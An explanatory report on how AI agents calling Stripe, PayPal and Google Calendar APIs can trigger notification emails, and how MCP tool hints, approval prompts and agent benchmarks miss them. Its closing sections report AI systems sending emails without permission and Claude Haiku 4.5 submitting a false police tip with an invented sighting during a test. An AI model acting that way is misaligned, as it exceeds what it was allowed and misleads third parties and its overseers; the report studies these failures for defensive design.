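A wrapper can trigger receipts by accident if its developer treats `receipt_email` as an ordinary customer detail. Somebody who took payments through Cognito Forms, an online form builder, had this problem and asked how to stop the receipts in *disable stripe email receipt being triggered by cognitoforms payment form*. The answer was to stop passing the customer's email address to Stripe, because Stripe sent receipts even when the account's dashboard showed them as turned off.

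Stripe lets a marketplace platform take payments for many sellers. If a payment goes directly to a seller's account, that seller's email settings apply instead of the platform's. Some sellers can change these settings themselves. An agent working for the platform could therefore make identical charges for two sellers, and only one customer would get an email. The gate should look up each seller's setting or assume that a receipt will go out.

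### Why tests miss the email

Developers normally try out payment tools in test mode, where no real money moves. The wrapper selects the mode through its API key, so the agent's arguments look the same in both. The emails don't:

- Test payments don't trigger automatic receipts, even if the call sets `receipt_email`.
- Sending an invoice by hand produces no email in test mode, but Stripe still reports an `invoice.sent` event to the company's software, according to Stripe's *Send an invoice for manual payment*.
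- In Stripe's isolated test environments, called sandboxes, requests for bank details go only to email addresses linked to the business's own Stripe account.

A developer who charged a test customer 20 times would see no receipts in the inbox and might label the tool as one that sends no email. The same call could then email a receipt to the first real customer. A developer who relied on the event log instead would see `invoice.sent` and wrongly conclude that an email had gone out. The simulated services that researchers use to study agents can also omit emails that the real services would send.

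Stripe does let people send a test receipt manually from the dashboard, which shows what the email looks like but not which calls trigger it. To find that out, a developer can make four small live payments with their own card and email address, one for each cell of the table above. Refunding them would also test the refund emails, although Stripe keeps its processing fees. The dashboard keeps logs of customer emails for 60 days, so the developer can tell whether Stripe didn't send an email or a spam filter caught it.

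Some agent tools mention the difference between test and live mode. The description of Pipedream's *Send Invoice*, a third-party tool that agents can use through MCP, includes a note that Stripe sends no emails in test mode. The note is useful to developers, and an agent can infer from it that a live call will email someone.

### Invoices that go out after the agent has finished

A receipt for a card payment normally follows soon after the call. Other payment methods, such as bank debits, take longer to confirm, and Stripe waits for the confirmation. Invoices can involve a delay even when nothing is slow. Suppose Kim's employer wants to pay for the course on an invoice, and the agent creates one:

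```
POST /v1/invoices

customer=cus_kim_employer
collection_method=send_invoice
days_until_due=30
auto_advance=true
```

The agent then adds the price of the course and reports that the invoice is ready. What happens next doesn't require the agent:

1. Stripe keeps the invoice as a draft, which anyone with access to the account can still edit or delete.
2. It notifies the company's own software about the draft. Once that software acknowledges the notice, Stripe waits an hour.
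3. It finalizes the invoice, which fixes the amount and the customer's details and makes the invoice payable.
4. It emails the invoice to the employer, with a PDF attached by default.
5. If the company has switched reminders on, Stripe may send more emails before, on or after the due date.

Stripe's *Status transitions and finalization* explains that if the company's software doesn't acknowledge the notice, Stripe finalizes the invoice after 72 hours. A fault in that software could delay the email from Friday afternoon to Monday. A supervisor who reviewed only the agent's session would have seen a draft invoice and no email.

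The gate has to allow or block this call when the agent creates the invoice, because there may be no later call to block. A wrapper could also use the delay to show the user all the drafts that Stripe will finalize within the hour, so that the user can delete a wrong one before the customer receives it.

Finalizing an invoice copies the customer's email address onto it and locks the address, name and amount. To fix a wrong address, the company must void the invoice, duplicate it and edit the copy. Sending the copy the usual way generates another email.

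Setting the `auto_advance` parameter to false stops Stripe from automatically emailing the invoice and any reminders. According to Stripe's *Automatic invoice advancement*, it also stops attempts to collect the money, so the company has to do that itself. It doesn't stop receipts, so the customer may still get one after paying.

An answer in *Issues with invoice creation API*, an older developer thread, gives false as the default for this kind of invoice, but recommends explicitly setting it to false so that nothing is sent without a request. Invoices created in the dashboard advance automatically by default.

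When `collection_method` is `charge_automatically`, Stripe charges a saved payment method and doesn't email the invoice. When it is `send_invoice`, Stripe emails the invoice and leaves the customer to pay. Stripe's *Create and send an invoice* uses `send_invoice` in its example to prevent unintentional charges, so avoiding a charge this way means emailing the customer.

The email can also reach people the agent doesn't know about. A company can use the Stripe dashboard to store extra recipients for a customer's billing emails, including a CC list. These recipients can't be added through the API, according to Stripe's *Send customer emails*. A gate that reads only the customer's main address might show one recipient when the employer's whole accounts department will get the invoice.

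### PayPal's notification settings

PayPal's invoicing API makes the email easier to see. A new invoice starts as a draft, and PayPal doesn't notify the customer until the agent makes a second call to send it. That second call accepts two notification settings, which PayPal's *Send invoice* defines with opposite defaults:

| Setting | Who gets the email | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `send_to_recipient` | The customer | On |
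| `send_to_invoicer` | The business | Off |

With these defaults, PayPal notifies the customer about the invoice but not the agent's user. A wrapper should probably turn on the second setting so that the user gets a copy of what the agent sent. PayPal's sample request does this and omits `send_to_recipient`, so the customer gets the email too.

Setting `send_to_recipient` to false makes the invoice payable without emailing the customer, which suits a business that wants to share the payment link itself or print a QR code. The setting has no effect on invoices with a future issue date, which PayPal schedules and sends on that date. If the agent sets `send_to_recipient` to false in December on an invoice dated 1 January, the customer will still get it on 1 January.

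A developer could easily miss the exception because PayPal's *Reference*, a shorter guide to the same API, describes scheduled invoices and the silent option in the same entry without mentioning that the two don't work together. A gate that lets silent invoices through must also check the issue date. If the agent finds a mistake in time, it can delete the scheduled invoice, and PayPal won't send it.

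PayPal also stores CC addresses with an invoice, and it sends the notice to all of them if the call omits `additional_recipients`. The caller can name a smaller group from the stored list but can't add anyone new. PayPal ignores any subject line or note the caller supplies for the email and uses its own text, so an agent can't add a message as it can when sharing a Drive file.

Retrying a request to send a PayPal invoice is safer than retrying with Google's calendar. Sending the same invoice a second time has no effect, so a client that doesn't receive PayPal's response can repeat the call without emailing the customer again. Each reminder, however, sends a new email. PayPal allows two reminders a day for each invoice, so an agent could send 14 in a week about the same invoice.

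### Calls that send an email without moving money

Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a charge can't be in the lowest class for changes, because the agent can't restore the earlier state exactly. A refund returns the money, but Stripe keeps its fee and the customer may have seen both transactions. A sensible policy would require the agent to ask a person before charging Kim, even if no receipt went out. Turning off the receipt shouldn't lower the class, since Kim still pays the $200 and can see the charge on a bank statement.

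Several calls are different because the email is their main effect on the outside world. The clearest example is changing the address on an old payment:

```
POST /v1/charges/ch_kim_course

receipt_email=kim@new-employer.example
```

Stripe's *Update a charge* states that changing `receipt_email` sends a new receipt to the new address, so an edit that looks like a correction to a record also sends an email. If the agent mistypes the address, a stranger can learn what the customer bought and for how much. The same request can add an internal order number, and Stripe doesn't describe any email for that change. A gate on the agent's API calls therefore needs to check which fields the agent is changing.

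According to an answer in *Add the ability to re-send payment receipts via the API* (2017), Stripe sends the new receipt only if the address differs from the old one. If an agent is asked to resend a receipt to the same address and nothing happens, it might change the address to a temporary one and then change it back. Under that rule, Stripe would send two receipts, one of them to the wrong address.

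The customer can also see the payment's `description`, because automatic receipts include it. Stripe calls the field an arbitrary string and shows it in the dashboard, so an agent may use it for an internal note such as "second complaint, handle with care". If somebody later sends the customer a new receipt, it could include that note.

Filling in missing email addresses in customer records may not trigger any emails that day, but if the account has receipts switched on, each of those customers may start getting an emailed receipt for every later payment. The agent that makes the next charge will have no reason to know that it could now trigger an email.

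An agent can also email a customer an invoice that the customer has already paid. Stripe's request for this has no parameters, and the email doesn't mention the payment. The agent chooses to send this email, since sending is the purpose of the call, but may not realize that the customer could read it as a new demand for money.

When an invoice is for $0 or any other amount below the minimum Stripe can charge, Stripe marks it as paid without charging anyone and sends no receipt because there was no payment. Stripe's explanation of this rule doesn't cover whether the customer still gets the invoice itself. A gate that ranks calls by the amount of money would put a $0 invoice at the bottom, even though it might produce an email. Until a developer has tried one in live mode, it is better to treat it like any other invoice that the agent finalizes with `send_invoice`.

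### When the business has to send something

Turning off a payment email can be a mistake, because some laws require businesses to give customers a record. The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, for example, requires online sellers to confirm a consumer's purchase in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. A seller that sends its own confirmation can turn off Stripe's receipt, but if that receipt is the only confirmation, the seller may break the rule when an agent suppresses it.

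Stripe tells businesses to include links for managing subscriptions in their billing emails, to avoid problems under US federal and California cancellation rules. This advice is about the emails' content and doesn't establish that the law requires each email. But if customers depend on that link, suppressing the email removes their easiest way to cancel.

The law can also restrict these emails. Stripe's *Privacy Practices for Refunds to End Customer Bank Account (Business Users)* makes the business responsible for obtaining any consent its customers must give before Stripe emails them about a refund. If an agent finds a customer's personal address in an old message and enters it to speed up a refund, the customer may not have given that consent.

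An agent can't tell from the API which payment emails a company must send, because that depends on where the customer lives, what the company sells and which other emails it already sends. The company should decide once which payment emails it needs and lock those settings, so that an agent trying to reduce unwanted messages can't turn them off. For a payment the user has approved, the API wrapper should normally leave the receipt on, because the customer may spot a wrong amount before the company does.

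## How existing risk labels treat these tools

A company that connects an agent to dozens of tools may rely on existing labels, such as a vendor's risk ratings or the four MCP hints, instead of studying each tool's documentation. Most of these labels describe what a call does to a record, but not who gets notified about it.

### Ratings that rely on deleting the event

PolicyLayer sells a gateway that checks an agent's calls before they reach an MCP server. It also publishes risk ratings for individual tools, including several third-party tools that create Google Calendar events. It rates these three as medium risk, for slightly different reasons:

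- PolicyLayer's *create_event* calls the severity low in its explanation, despite the medium rating, because creating an event doesn't delete data, move money or trigger unpredictable outside processes. It describes the creation as reversible, since someone can delete the event, and a few lines later as irreversible.
- PolicyLayer's *createCalendarEvent* mentions that a malicious agent could spam people with invitations, but considers the impact "containable and reversible".
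- PolicyLayer's *calendar_create_event* gives the reason that people can change or delete events later.

These tools get the rating because their actions can be undone, but undoing one can send a second message. If a tool has emailed Dana about the budget review, for example, deleting the event may also send Dana a cancellation.

PolicyLayer's recommended rule for `create_event` would also block that undo. It allows `create_event` but denies every other tool on the server unless the customer permits it, so the agent could create an event by mistake but not delete it. The rule limits creation to 30 calls a minute, which helps if an agent gets stuck in a loop, but a single call could still invite 200 people.

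PolicyLayer's *delete_event* rates a similar tool that deletes events as critical and recommends hiding it from agents, on the grounds that the event is lost for good. In Google Calendar, the organizer can restore a deleted event, so the loss may be smaller than the rating suggests. PolicyLayer doesn't mention cancellation emails.

| Call | PolicyLayer's rating | What other people may receive |
|---|---|---|
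| Create a private reminder | Medium | Nothing |
| Create a meeting with 50 guests | Medium | 50 invitations |
| Delete a private reminder | Critical | Nothing |
| Delete a meeting with 50 guests | Critical | 50 cancellations |

The ratings may still suit some of these tools, because a wrapper that can't add guests, or that keeps the REST API's default, won't send an invitation. But PolicyLayer quotes only each tool's name and short description as evidence, and neither shows whether the tool sends invitations.

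Some researchers judge reversibility in a similar way. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes a system that finds and repairs an agent's mistaken steps. Its rubric requires the system to name the request in the API documentation that would reverse each change, or explain why none exists. This test is stricter than guessing from the tool's name, but creating an event would still count as reversible, because Google documents a request to delete one.

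### Why a verb can't carry a notification

StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, generates MCP hints from a single word. In StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), each action declares one or more effects from a list of five: read, write, delete, search and execute. StackOne then computes three of the hints:

- `readOnlyHint` is true if every effect is read or search.
- `destructiveHint` is true if any effect is delete.
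- `openWorldHint` is always true, because every action calls an outside company's API.

A calendar tool that creates events would declare `write`, so StackOne would label it as not read-only, not destructive and open-world. These hints would be the same for a lunch reminder, a silent entry in Dana's calendar and an emailed invitation to 50 people, because `write` describes only the change to the event. Whether the service notifies anyone depends on the guest list and the effective setting.

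The open-world hint doesn't help either, because a tool that only lists contacts gets the same value. Google gives its own `create_event` the opposite value, although both event-creation tools would do the same job.

StackOne lets an action declare several effects, so it could add `notify` to the list. But MCP has no matching hint, so StackOne would have to express it through an existing one. Authors can already override the computed hints, for example by marking an invitation tool as destructive. StackOne leaves `idempotentHint` for authors to set because it considers the type of web request a poor guide to whether a call is safe to repeat. A verb is likewise a poor guide to whether a call will notify other people.

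*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) adds more detail to the verb. Its simulated calendar and shop tools each have one of four effects (pure, read, write or destructive), a flag for safe repetition and a list of the resources the call reads and changes. An agent's run counts as safe if it meets three conditions:

- The user confirmed every destructive call beforehand.
- The agent didn't repeat any write that is unsafe to repeat.
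- It read the current state before changing it.

Under these rules, an agent could move the budget review without asking, even if the service emailed every guest. The third condition would at least require the agent to read the event first, which could show it the guest list. But the resource list for `update_event` contains only the event, not the guests' inboxes.

### How Codex turns hints into prompts

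These labels matter most in clients that use them to decide when to ask for approval, such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI, Codex always requires approval for a tool whose server marks it as destructive, even if the server also marks it as read-only.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default behavior of 41 open-source clients and developer kits through their source code. Only Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, used the hints to decide whether a destructive call needed approval. By default, it asks before running a tool unless the tool is marked not destructive and either read-only or closed-world.

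| Tool | Relevant hints | Codex CLI's default |
|---|---|---|
| Google's `create_event` | Not destructive, closed-world | Runs without asking |
| A calendar tool labeled "write" by StackOne | Not destructive, open-world | Asks |
| GitHub's `add_issue_comment` | Not read-only, others omitted | Asks |
| A calendar wrapper without hints | None | Asks |

Under this rule, Codex CLI would let Google's tool email every guest without asking the user, but would ask before using an unlabeled wrapper that emails nobody. Codex CLI can display the approval forms that Google's server sends, but the server may not send one for a new event with guests.

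Users can correct this themselves. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* documents an approval mode for each server and exceptions for individual tools. A user could set the calendar server to `prompt`, but Codex would then also ask for approval for private reminders.

Other Codex settings depend on the same hints. Vaughan explains in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* that an administrator can block all of an app's destructive tools or all of its open-world tools. Neither setting would block Google's `create_event`, because Google sets both hints to false. Vaughan also describes an "Allow and remember" option for some connected apps, which stores an approval for the rest of the session under the names of the server, connector and tool. If the user chose this option when the agent created a private reminder, the agent could later use the same tool to invite 50 people without another prompt.

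A newer Codex mode, described in *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), avoids the problem with Google's hints. It runs read-only tools without asking and asks the user before running any others. Google marks `create_event` as not read-only, so Codex should ask before using it.

For most clients, better hints would change nothing. Yao and colleagues found that 32 of the 41 had no approval step by default, and most of those that did ask would have asked whatever the destructive hint was. The team also estimated what would happen if every client asked about all tools except those marked read-only or non-destructive. Among 25 applications, the share of pairings in which a destructive tool could run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The share of harmless tools that also triggered a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. (This second figure covers only harmless tools that an automated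 filter had flagged as possibly destructive.)

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labeled safe in their own hints. Yao and colleagues count sending messages as destructive, so `create_event` would belong in this group if an invitation counts as a message. They don't specify in their coding guide whether a message that accompanies another change counts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of tool authors

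OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, which covers public connectors, requires authors to mark a tool as destructive if it can cause irreversible outcomes, including messages that nobody can undo. The rule applies even if this happens only in some modes, "through default parameters, or through indirect side effects". An invitation that Google sends because the agent omitted `notificationLevel` fits that wording closely.

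OpenAI also requires the open-world hint for tools that send messages to external recipients. Google's values for `create_event` seem to conflict with both requirements. An author who followed OpenAI's rules would mark the tool as destructive and open-world, and Codex would then always ask before using it.

The disadvantage is that the label covers the whole tool, so Codex would also ask about a lunch reminder. An author could avoid this by offering one tool that creates events without guests and another that invites people, and labeling only the second as destructive.

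Authors must also justify each hint, but the justification can't override the hint. In OpenAI's example, an author describes a tool as "functionally read-only" although its server marks it as able to make changes. The author has to correct the hint on the server and have OpenAI scan the tools again.

After a connector is published, OpenAI periodically compares its tool definitions with the approved ones. OpenAI keeps using an old definition until the new one passes automated checks, but the calls go to the developer's live server. If a definition doesn't say whether the tool sends email by default, the developer could turn that default on without editing the definition, and the comparison would find no difference. Even a documented change takes effect on the server before OpenAI can review it.

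Anthropic asks for a title and all applicable hints for each tool, in particular `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, missing hints account for 30% of rejections from its directory. Anthropic also requires accurate descriptions and documentation, which gives a reviewer some basis for objecting to a calendar tool that doesn't mention invitations.

MCP's cautious defaults apply only when a hint is missing, so requiring authors to supply hints can make a client less careful. For example, an author may reasonably label a tool that creates events as non-destructive, because creating an event destroys nothing. OpenAI guards against this with its instruction about indirect side effects, which specifies the effects authors should count.

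Many server developers still supply no hints. Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that, of 194 servers that offered tools, 72 labeled every tool and 122 labeled none. In a larger census of 98,291 tools, Trofimov and Novikov found at least one hint on 74% of them. However, one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on each. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no hints.

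### The dispute among MCP's maintainers

In March 2026, Model Context Protocol published an account of a dispute over the hints that began when they were first proposed. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the hints would be useful if clients could trust them, but asked what a client could do with a hint that might be false. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. The hints stayed in the standard, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

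In practice, most clients treat installing a server as a decision to trust it. But users can trust a server and still not know about its built-in notifications. For example, a company may have good reason to trust Google but still not learn from Google's hints that `create_event` emails people.

Another maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, objected to an early draft of new hints because it wasn't clear how a client would behave differently. That objection became the first of five questions that the maintainers now suggest asking about any proposed hint. A hint that a tool may notify other people would do fairly well on them:

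- Would it change what a client does? A client could look up the guest list and show it to the user before the call.
- Does it need a trusted server? A warning is useful from any server, since believing a false one costs only an extra prompt. An assurance that nobody gets a message is useful only from a trusted server.
- Could a private field do the same job? A company that runs both the server and the client could use MCP's `_meta` field, but ordinary clients wouldn't recognize it.
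- Does it help a client judge combinations of tools? If the agent has read a confidential file and a stranger's web page, an invitation could carry the file's contents to an outsider.
- Is it a hint or a guarantee? It could only be a hint, because Google warns that some emails may go out even when the caller asks for none.

The strongest objection to a notification hint is that users might not see it. When the maintainers wrote their account, no MCP client displayed hints in its approval prompts. The hint could make a client prompt users for approval more often without telling them that an email would go out.

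### Testing egress and reversibility on an invitation

*MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris) describes two proposed hints that come closer to covering notifications. `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data outside the system, for example by emailing or publishing it. `reversibleHint` would separate reversible effects, such as moving a file to the trash, from permanent ones.

The budget review shows where each would help. Dana is a colleague, and Pat works for a supplier:

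| Call to `create_event` | Does data leave the company? | Can the agent undo it fully? |
|---|---|---|
| No guests | No | Yes |
| Dana, with an email | No | No |
| Pat, with an email | Yes | No |
| Pat, without an email, on Google Calendar | Yes | Only if Pat hasn't seen the entry |

The egress hint would be an improvement for Pat. It would also cover the silent call, which would look harmless from the email setting alone. The hint would cover Dana's email if the server's author drew the boundary around the user's own account, but not if the author drew it around the company. A client would need to know which boundary the author meant.

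A more basic problem with the reversibility hint is that authors could reasonably label the same tool differently. An author thinking of the calendar would call `create_event` reversible, as PolicyLayer does, but one thinking of Dana's inbox would not. The hint would work for notifications only if its definition required authors to consider messages that people had already received.

Both proposals also give each tool one fixed value, while the correct answers in the table vary by call. Marking `create_event` as able to send data out is accurate, but the same label applies when the event has no guests.

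### Where the proposals stand

The maintainers listed five open proposals in March 2026, and none was specifically about notifying people:

| Proposal | Subject | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Trust and sensitivity | Draft |
| 1984 | Hints for governance and user interfaces | Draft |
| 1561 | Unsafe output | Proposal |
| 1560 | Secrets | Proposal |
| 1487 | Trusted tools | Proposal |

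None of the proposals had entered the standard by April, according to Vaughan, and in July Trofimov and Novikov still counted only the original four hints. There are now six proposals, according to Model Context Protocol's charter for a group that studies the hints. The group can recommend changes but can't adopt them.

The charter also leaves open whether MCP should add runtime annotations, which could change from one call to the next. A client could send the proposed arguments for the budget review to the server and learn that the call would email one person, then get a different answer for the lunch reminder. As of November 2026, the question was still open and MCP had no such mechanism.

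Proposal 1913 would attach labels to a tool's responses. These labels could indicate that an email had gone out, which Google's current response doesn't do. But they would arrive after the call, too late to be used in an approval prompt.

Researchers have labeled individual calls outside the standard. *Do I Need the Cloud?* classes rescheduling with a notice as an externally visible change, and it puts `cancel_meeting(notify_all=True)` in its highest tier when someone outside organized the event. People wrote these rules by hand for a simulated set of tools. The system uses the tiers to help decide whether a small model or a stronger one should handle a step, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tiers would improve approval prompts.

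### Inferring risk from code and descriptions

Many servers supply no hints, so researchers have tried to determine automatically what tools do. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that compares a tool's description with its code. The checker collects the tool's main function, the helper functions it calls and any sensitive operations, such as web requests. It then prompts a language model to judge whether the description and code agree and, separately, whether they conflict. If the two answers contradict each other, a third prompt is used to decide between them.

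On 400 real tools that people had labeled, asking only the first question found 47% of the inconsistencies. Asking only the second found all of them but raised more false alarms. The full method, which asks both, found 97% and classified 96.75% of the tools correctly. In a survey of 19,200 tools, it flagged 1,907 as inconsistent, and about a quarter of those had undeclared side effects.

Shi and colleagues divide these side effects into heavy resource use, changes to stored data and leaks of sensitive data, but have no category for notifying people. The checker would also have trouble finding Dana's invitation, because Google sends it and the wrapper's code contains no mail function. It would need Google's documentation as well as the code to predict the email.

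*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) uses only a tool's description and other published details to predict whether hidden instructions could reach an agent through it. Its risk labels matched human judgments 83.6% of the time on average, but less often when the evaluators could read the source code. This suggests that some risks are hard to judge from a description, even for people.

Searching for risky verbs works much less well. Yao and colleagues used a program that looked for words such as "delete" and "send", along with hints, warnings in descriptions and confirmation steps. In 40 repositories that they checked in full, it failed to flag 83% of the destructive tools. About half of the tools it missed were ones it never found in the code, and the others were ones it found but didn't recognize as destructive.

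Other work labels broader properties:

- *AgentBound* (2025) generates lists of the permissions that MCP servers need. For 28 of 48 servers, its list was identical to one written by people. A calendar server needs network access whether or not it emails guests, so that permission can't distinguish the two.
- Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts 177,436 tools into those that perceive, reason or act. It estimates the stakes from the occupations a tool supports, not from the people a call affects.
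- *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) includes "reaching a person" among ten kinds of effect, which is the closest match to a notification. A coding agent classified its own tools for this exercise, and the label doesn't separate an intended message from a built-in notification.

None of these methods tests whether a label correctly predicts a built-in notification, so their accuracy figures can't be applied to one.

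People also disagree about the labels that such methods would have to learn. Waghmare and Sufi reviewed 150 entries in their draft registry, and Sufi settled on a class for 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of these, 75 kept their draft class, 67 moved to a higher one and six moved to a lower one. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had placed in R1, the class for changes that an agent can reverse exactly. After the review, only two tools in the sample were in R1.

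## What agent tests and incidents show about accidental notifications

Risk labels only predict what an API call might do, so measuring how often agents notify people by accident would require counting the messages sent. Well-known tests of office agents mostly check whether the agent produced the right records or took the right actions, and recent incident reports mostly concern messages that an agent sent directly.

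### What WorkBench counts as a side effect

Researchers often test agents in a simulated workplace, a set of databases with tools for reading and changing them. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, with a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, customer records and a project board. It does not use real services such as Gmail because those require a login and change over time.

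In WorkBench, an agent has 26 tools and gets 690 tasks, such as canceling the next meeting with a colleague. After each task, a program compares all five databases with the correct result. Any change that doesn't match counts as a side effect, so an agent that fails without changing anything has none.

In 2024, GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks and caused side effects in 26%. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) ran 24 models on a corrected version of the tasks in June 2026. The best, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% and caused side effects in 1.9%. The corrections make comparisons with 2024 unreliable, and newer models may have seen the answers in training because the tasks have been public since then. But side-effect rates varied widely within the 2026 runs, from 1.9% to 44.3%.

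The cheap models did worse, and companies may well choose one for routine calendar work. Qwen3.5 caused side effects in 21.4% of tasks. It cost about a third of a cent per task, compared with 36 cents for Fable 5.

In these percentages, a wrong chart that only the user sees counts the same as an email to a stranger, so they don't measure accidental messages. In 2024, GPT-4 had its highest side-effect rate, 54%, on website statistics tasks, often because it drew a chart for the wrong dates. Its rate on email tasks was 6%.

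The best models now fail much less often, but when they do fail, they usually change something they shouldn't have. In Styles and Miller's figures, Fable 5 failed about 16 of the 690 tasks and caused side effects in about 13 of those. GPT-4 caused side effects in fewer than half of its failures in 2024. These figures don't support Styles and Miller's conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways.

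### A correct calendar can hide forty emails

WorkBench's calendar stores each event's name, start time, length and a single participant's address. It has no field for a notification setting or for whether the participant received an invitation.

Suppose the budget review has forty guests, and the user asks the agent to move it from ten o'clock to three. The table shows how a test that checks only the final calendar would score four possible runs. The last column assumes that the agent uses Google's MCP server and that each change sends one email per guest unless the agent turns notifications off.

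| What the agent does | Result of the test | Emails to guests |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the meeting with `notificationLevel` set to NONE | Pass | Usually 0 |
| Moves the meeting and leaves the setting out | Pass | 40 |
| Moves it to the wrong time, notices and corrects it | Pass | 80 |
| Can't find the meeting and changes nothing | Fail, no side effect | 0 |

The third agent passes because WorkBench deliberately lets agents recover from their mistakes. That is a fair way to judge whether an agent can do the job, but it ignores an email that forty people have already read.

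Sending the fewest emails isn't always best either, because the silent move in the first row may not reach guests on other calendar systems. A test that only counted messages would still reward the agent for making that move.

Adding automatic messages to the simulator wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the simulated calendar put forty notices in an outbox whenever someone moved the meeting. If the test's correct answer came from the same call, it would contain the same forty notices, and the agent would still pass. Somebody has to decide, for each task, who should and shouldn't be notified.

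WorkBench can detect when an agent creates an event it shouldn't have. In one task, the user suspects that a colleague, Dmitri, has overdue work and asks the agent to check and, if so, book a meeting called "Catch up on overdue tasks". Dmitri has two unfinished tasks due that day, but nothing overdue. The model booked the meeting anyway, and WorkBench correctly marked this as an error. With a real calendar that emails guests by default, Dmitri would also have received an invitation falsely implying that he had overdue work, and deleting the event wouldn't have undone that.

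Styles and Miller also find that the models that finish the most tasks do the least unintended damage. This may not hold for built-in notifications, because completing a task can trigger them. Correctly moving a meeting may send emails to forty people, whereas failing to find the meeting sends none. Better models could therefore cause more unwanted notices by completing more tasks, unless they also pay more attention to notification settings, which WorkBench doesn't test.

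### Payments in AppWorld and timed events in Gaia2

AppWorld, another simulation from 2024, covers payments as well as email. *Position* (2026), a paper on how language models could keep improving, says it has nine everyday apps and about 100 fictitious users, and that agents in it can't spend real money or spam anyone. The apps listed in *ProST* (2025) include Gmail, Venmo for payments and Splitwise for dividing shared expenses, but no calendar.

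AppWorld has 750 tasks. Its automated checks examine the final state and look for changes the task didn't call for, which AppWorld calls collateral damage. These checks should catch a payment to the wrong roommate. But if the agent pays the right one, an alert to that roommate is a normal consequence of the payment, so there is no reason for the checks to flag it.

The hardest 417 tasks use apps the agent hasn't seen in training. A similar set would help study notifications, because an agent may have learned how Google Calendar behaves but can't have learned the defaults of an app it hasn't seen.

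Meta's Agents Research Environments (ARE) is a platform for building simulations in which time passes and events happen while the agent works. Meta released it with a test called Gaia2, which has 800 scenarios plus 320 altered versions of some of them (*ARE*, 2025). Agents either pass or fail each scenario.

Gaia2's scoring could reveal more than WorkBench's because a program checks every action that changes the simulated world against the correct actions recorded by human annotators (*Gaia2*, 2026). An agent that moved the budget review twice would have an extra action on its record, even if the meeting ended up at the right time. If the calendar tool had a notification setting, the annotators could also specify the right value for each task.

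However, an invitation that a service sends automatically isn't one of the agent's actions, so this method has nothing to compare it with. To find out whether ARE's calendar simulates invitations, a developer could add an event with a guest and check whether a message appears among the events that follow.

Searching Gaia2's tools for "notification" finds `SystemApp_wait_for_notification`, which lets the agent pause until it is notified of something new. This result is misleading because these notifications go to the agent, not to Dana.

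The February 2026 paper describes the models of that time as underperforming on Gaia2 and predicts that future systems will solve it. Much stronger models have come out since, so that assessment is probably out of date. Researchers still use the test. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (October 2026) used a smaller set of 128 scenarios with 101 tools, including one that adds calendar events.

*Atomix*, which compared ways of holding back effects, did count messages at a real receiver. But it tested what gets sent when a workflow stops early, not how often an agent that finishes its work notifies someone unintentionally.

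### How a test could measure accidental notifications

A developer could extend any of these simulations by logging every message a real service would send, with its recipient and the call that triggered it. For each task, people would then mark which recipients the user wanted to notify, which ones should not have been notified, and for which ones it didn't matter. The score would count both unwanted and missing messages.

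It would also help to run each task twice, once on a calendar that emails guests by default and once on one that doesn't. An agent that considers whom to notify should notify the same people both times. If it sends forty emails in one run and none in the other, it left the decision to the default. Comparing the calendar before and after each run can't show this, because the calendar looks the same in both runs.

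When the test ends, evaluators could ask the agent whom it notified, because an agent that knowingly sent forty invitations needs different instructions from one that thinks it only edited an entry.

The log has to match the live service's behavior, and a vendor's test environment may behave differently. Stripe's test mode, for example, doesn't send automatic receipts. Somebody would also have to update the simulator when a vendor changes its notification rules, as GitHub did for mentions in commit messages.

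### Emails that agents sent without permission

Several incidents from 2026 involve unwanted messages, but in these cases the agent reportedly sent the message itself.

Instinct is an invitation-only personal assistant from Spear Street Technology. In August, The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reported complaints from early testers. One tester, Moxxie Ventures founder Katie Jacobs Stanton, said Instinct had sent an "innocuous" email on her behalf.

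The same problem has occurred with larger companies' models. NDTV reported in February that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without human permission, citing the company's risk report. In September, a user made an unconfirmed claim that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the user's Gmail account, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026).

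Requiring approval for every email tool would address these cases, but it wouldn't stop the invitation to Dana, because the agent never calls an email tool.

### The false police tip

The best-documented case comes from a test at Anthropic in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip through a web form. It claimed to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description of the killer, but the page contained no such description.

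Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts unintended actions into four categories: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on fetching web pages. A notification that a service sends automatically doesn't fit naturally into any of them.

The tip wasn't a built-in notification either, because the form's purpose is to tell the police something. Submitting it may have triggered one, though. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the submission triggered a notification email, which went to spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) instead says that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. In both accounts, a spam filter seems to have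 kept a false lead from reaching investigators.

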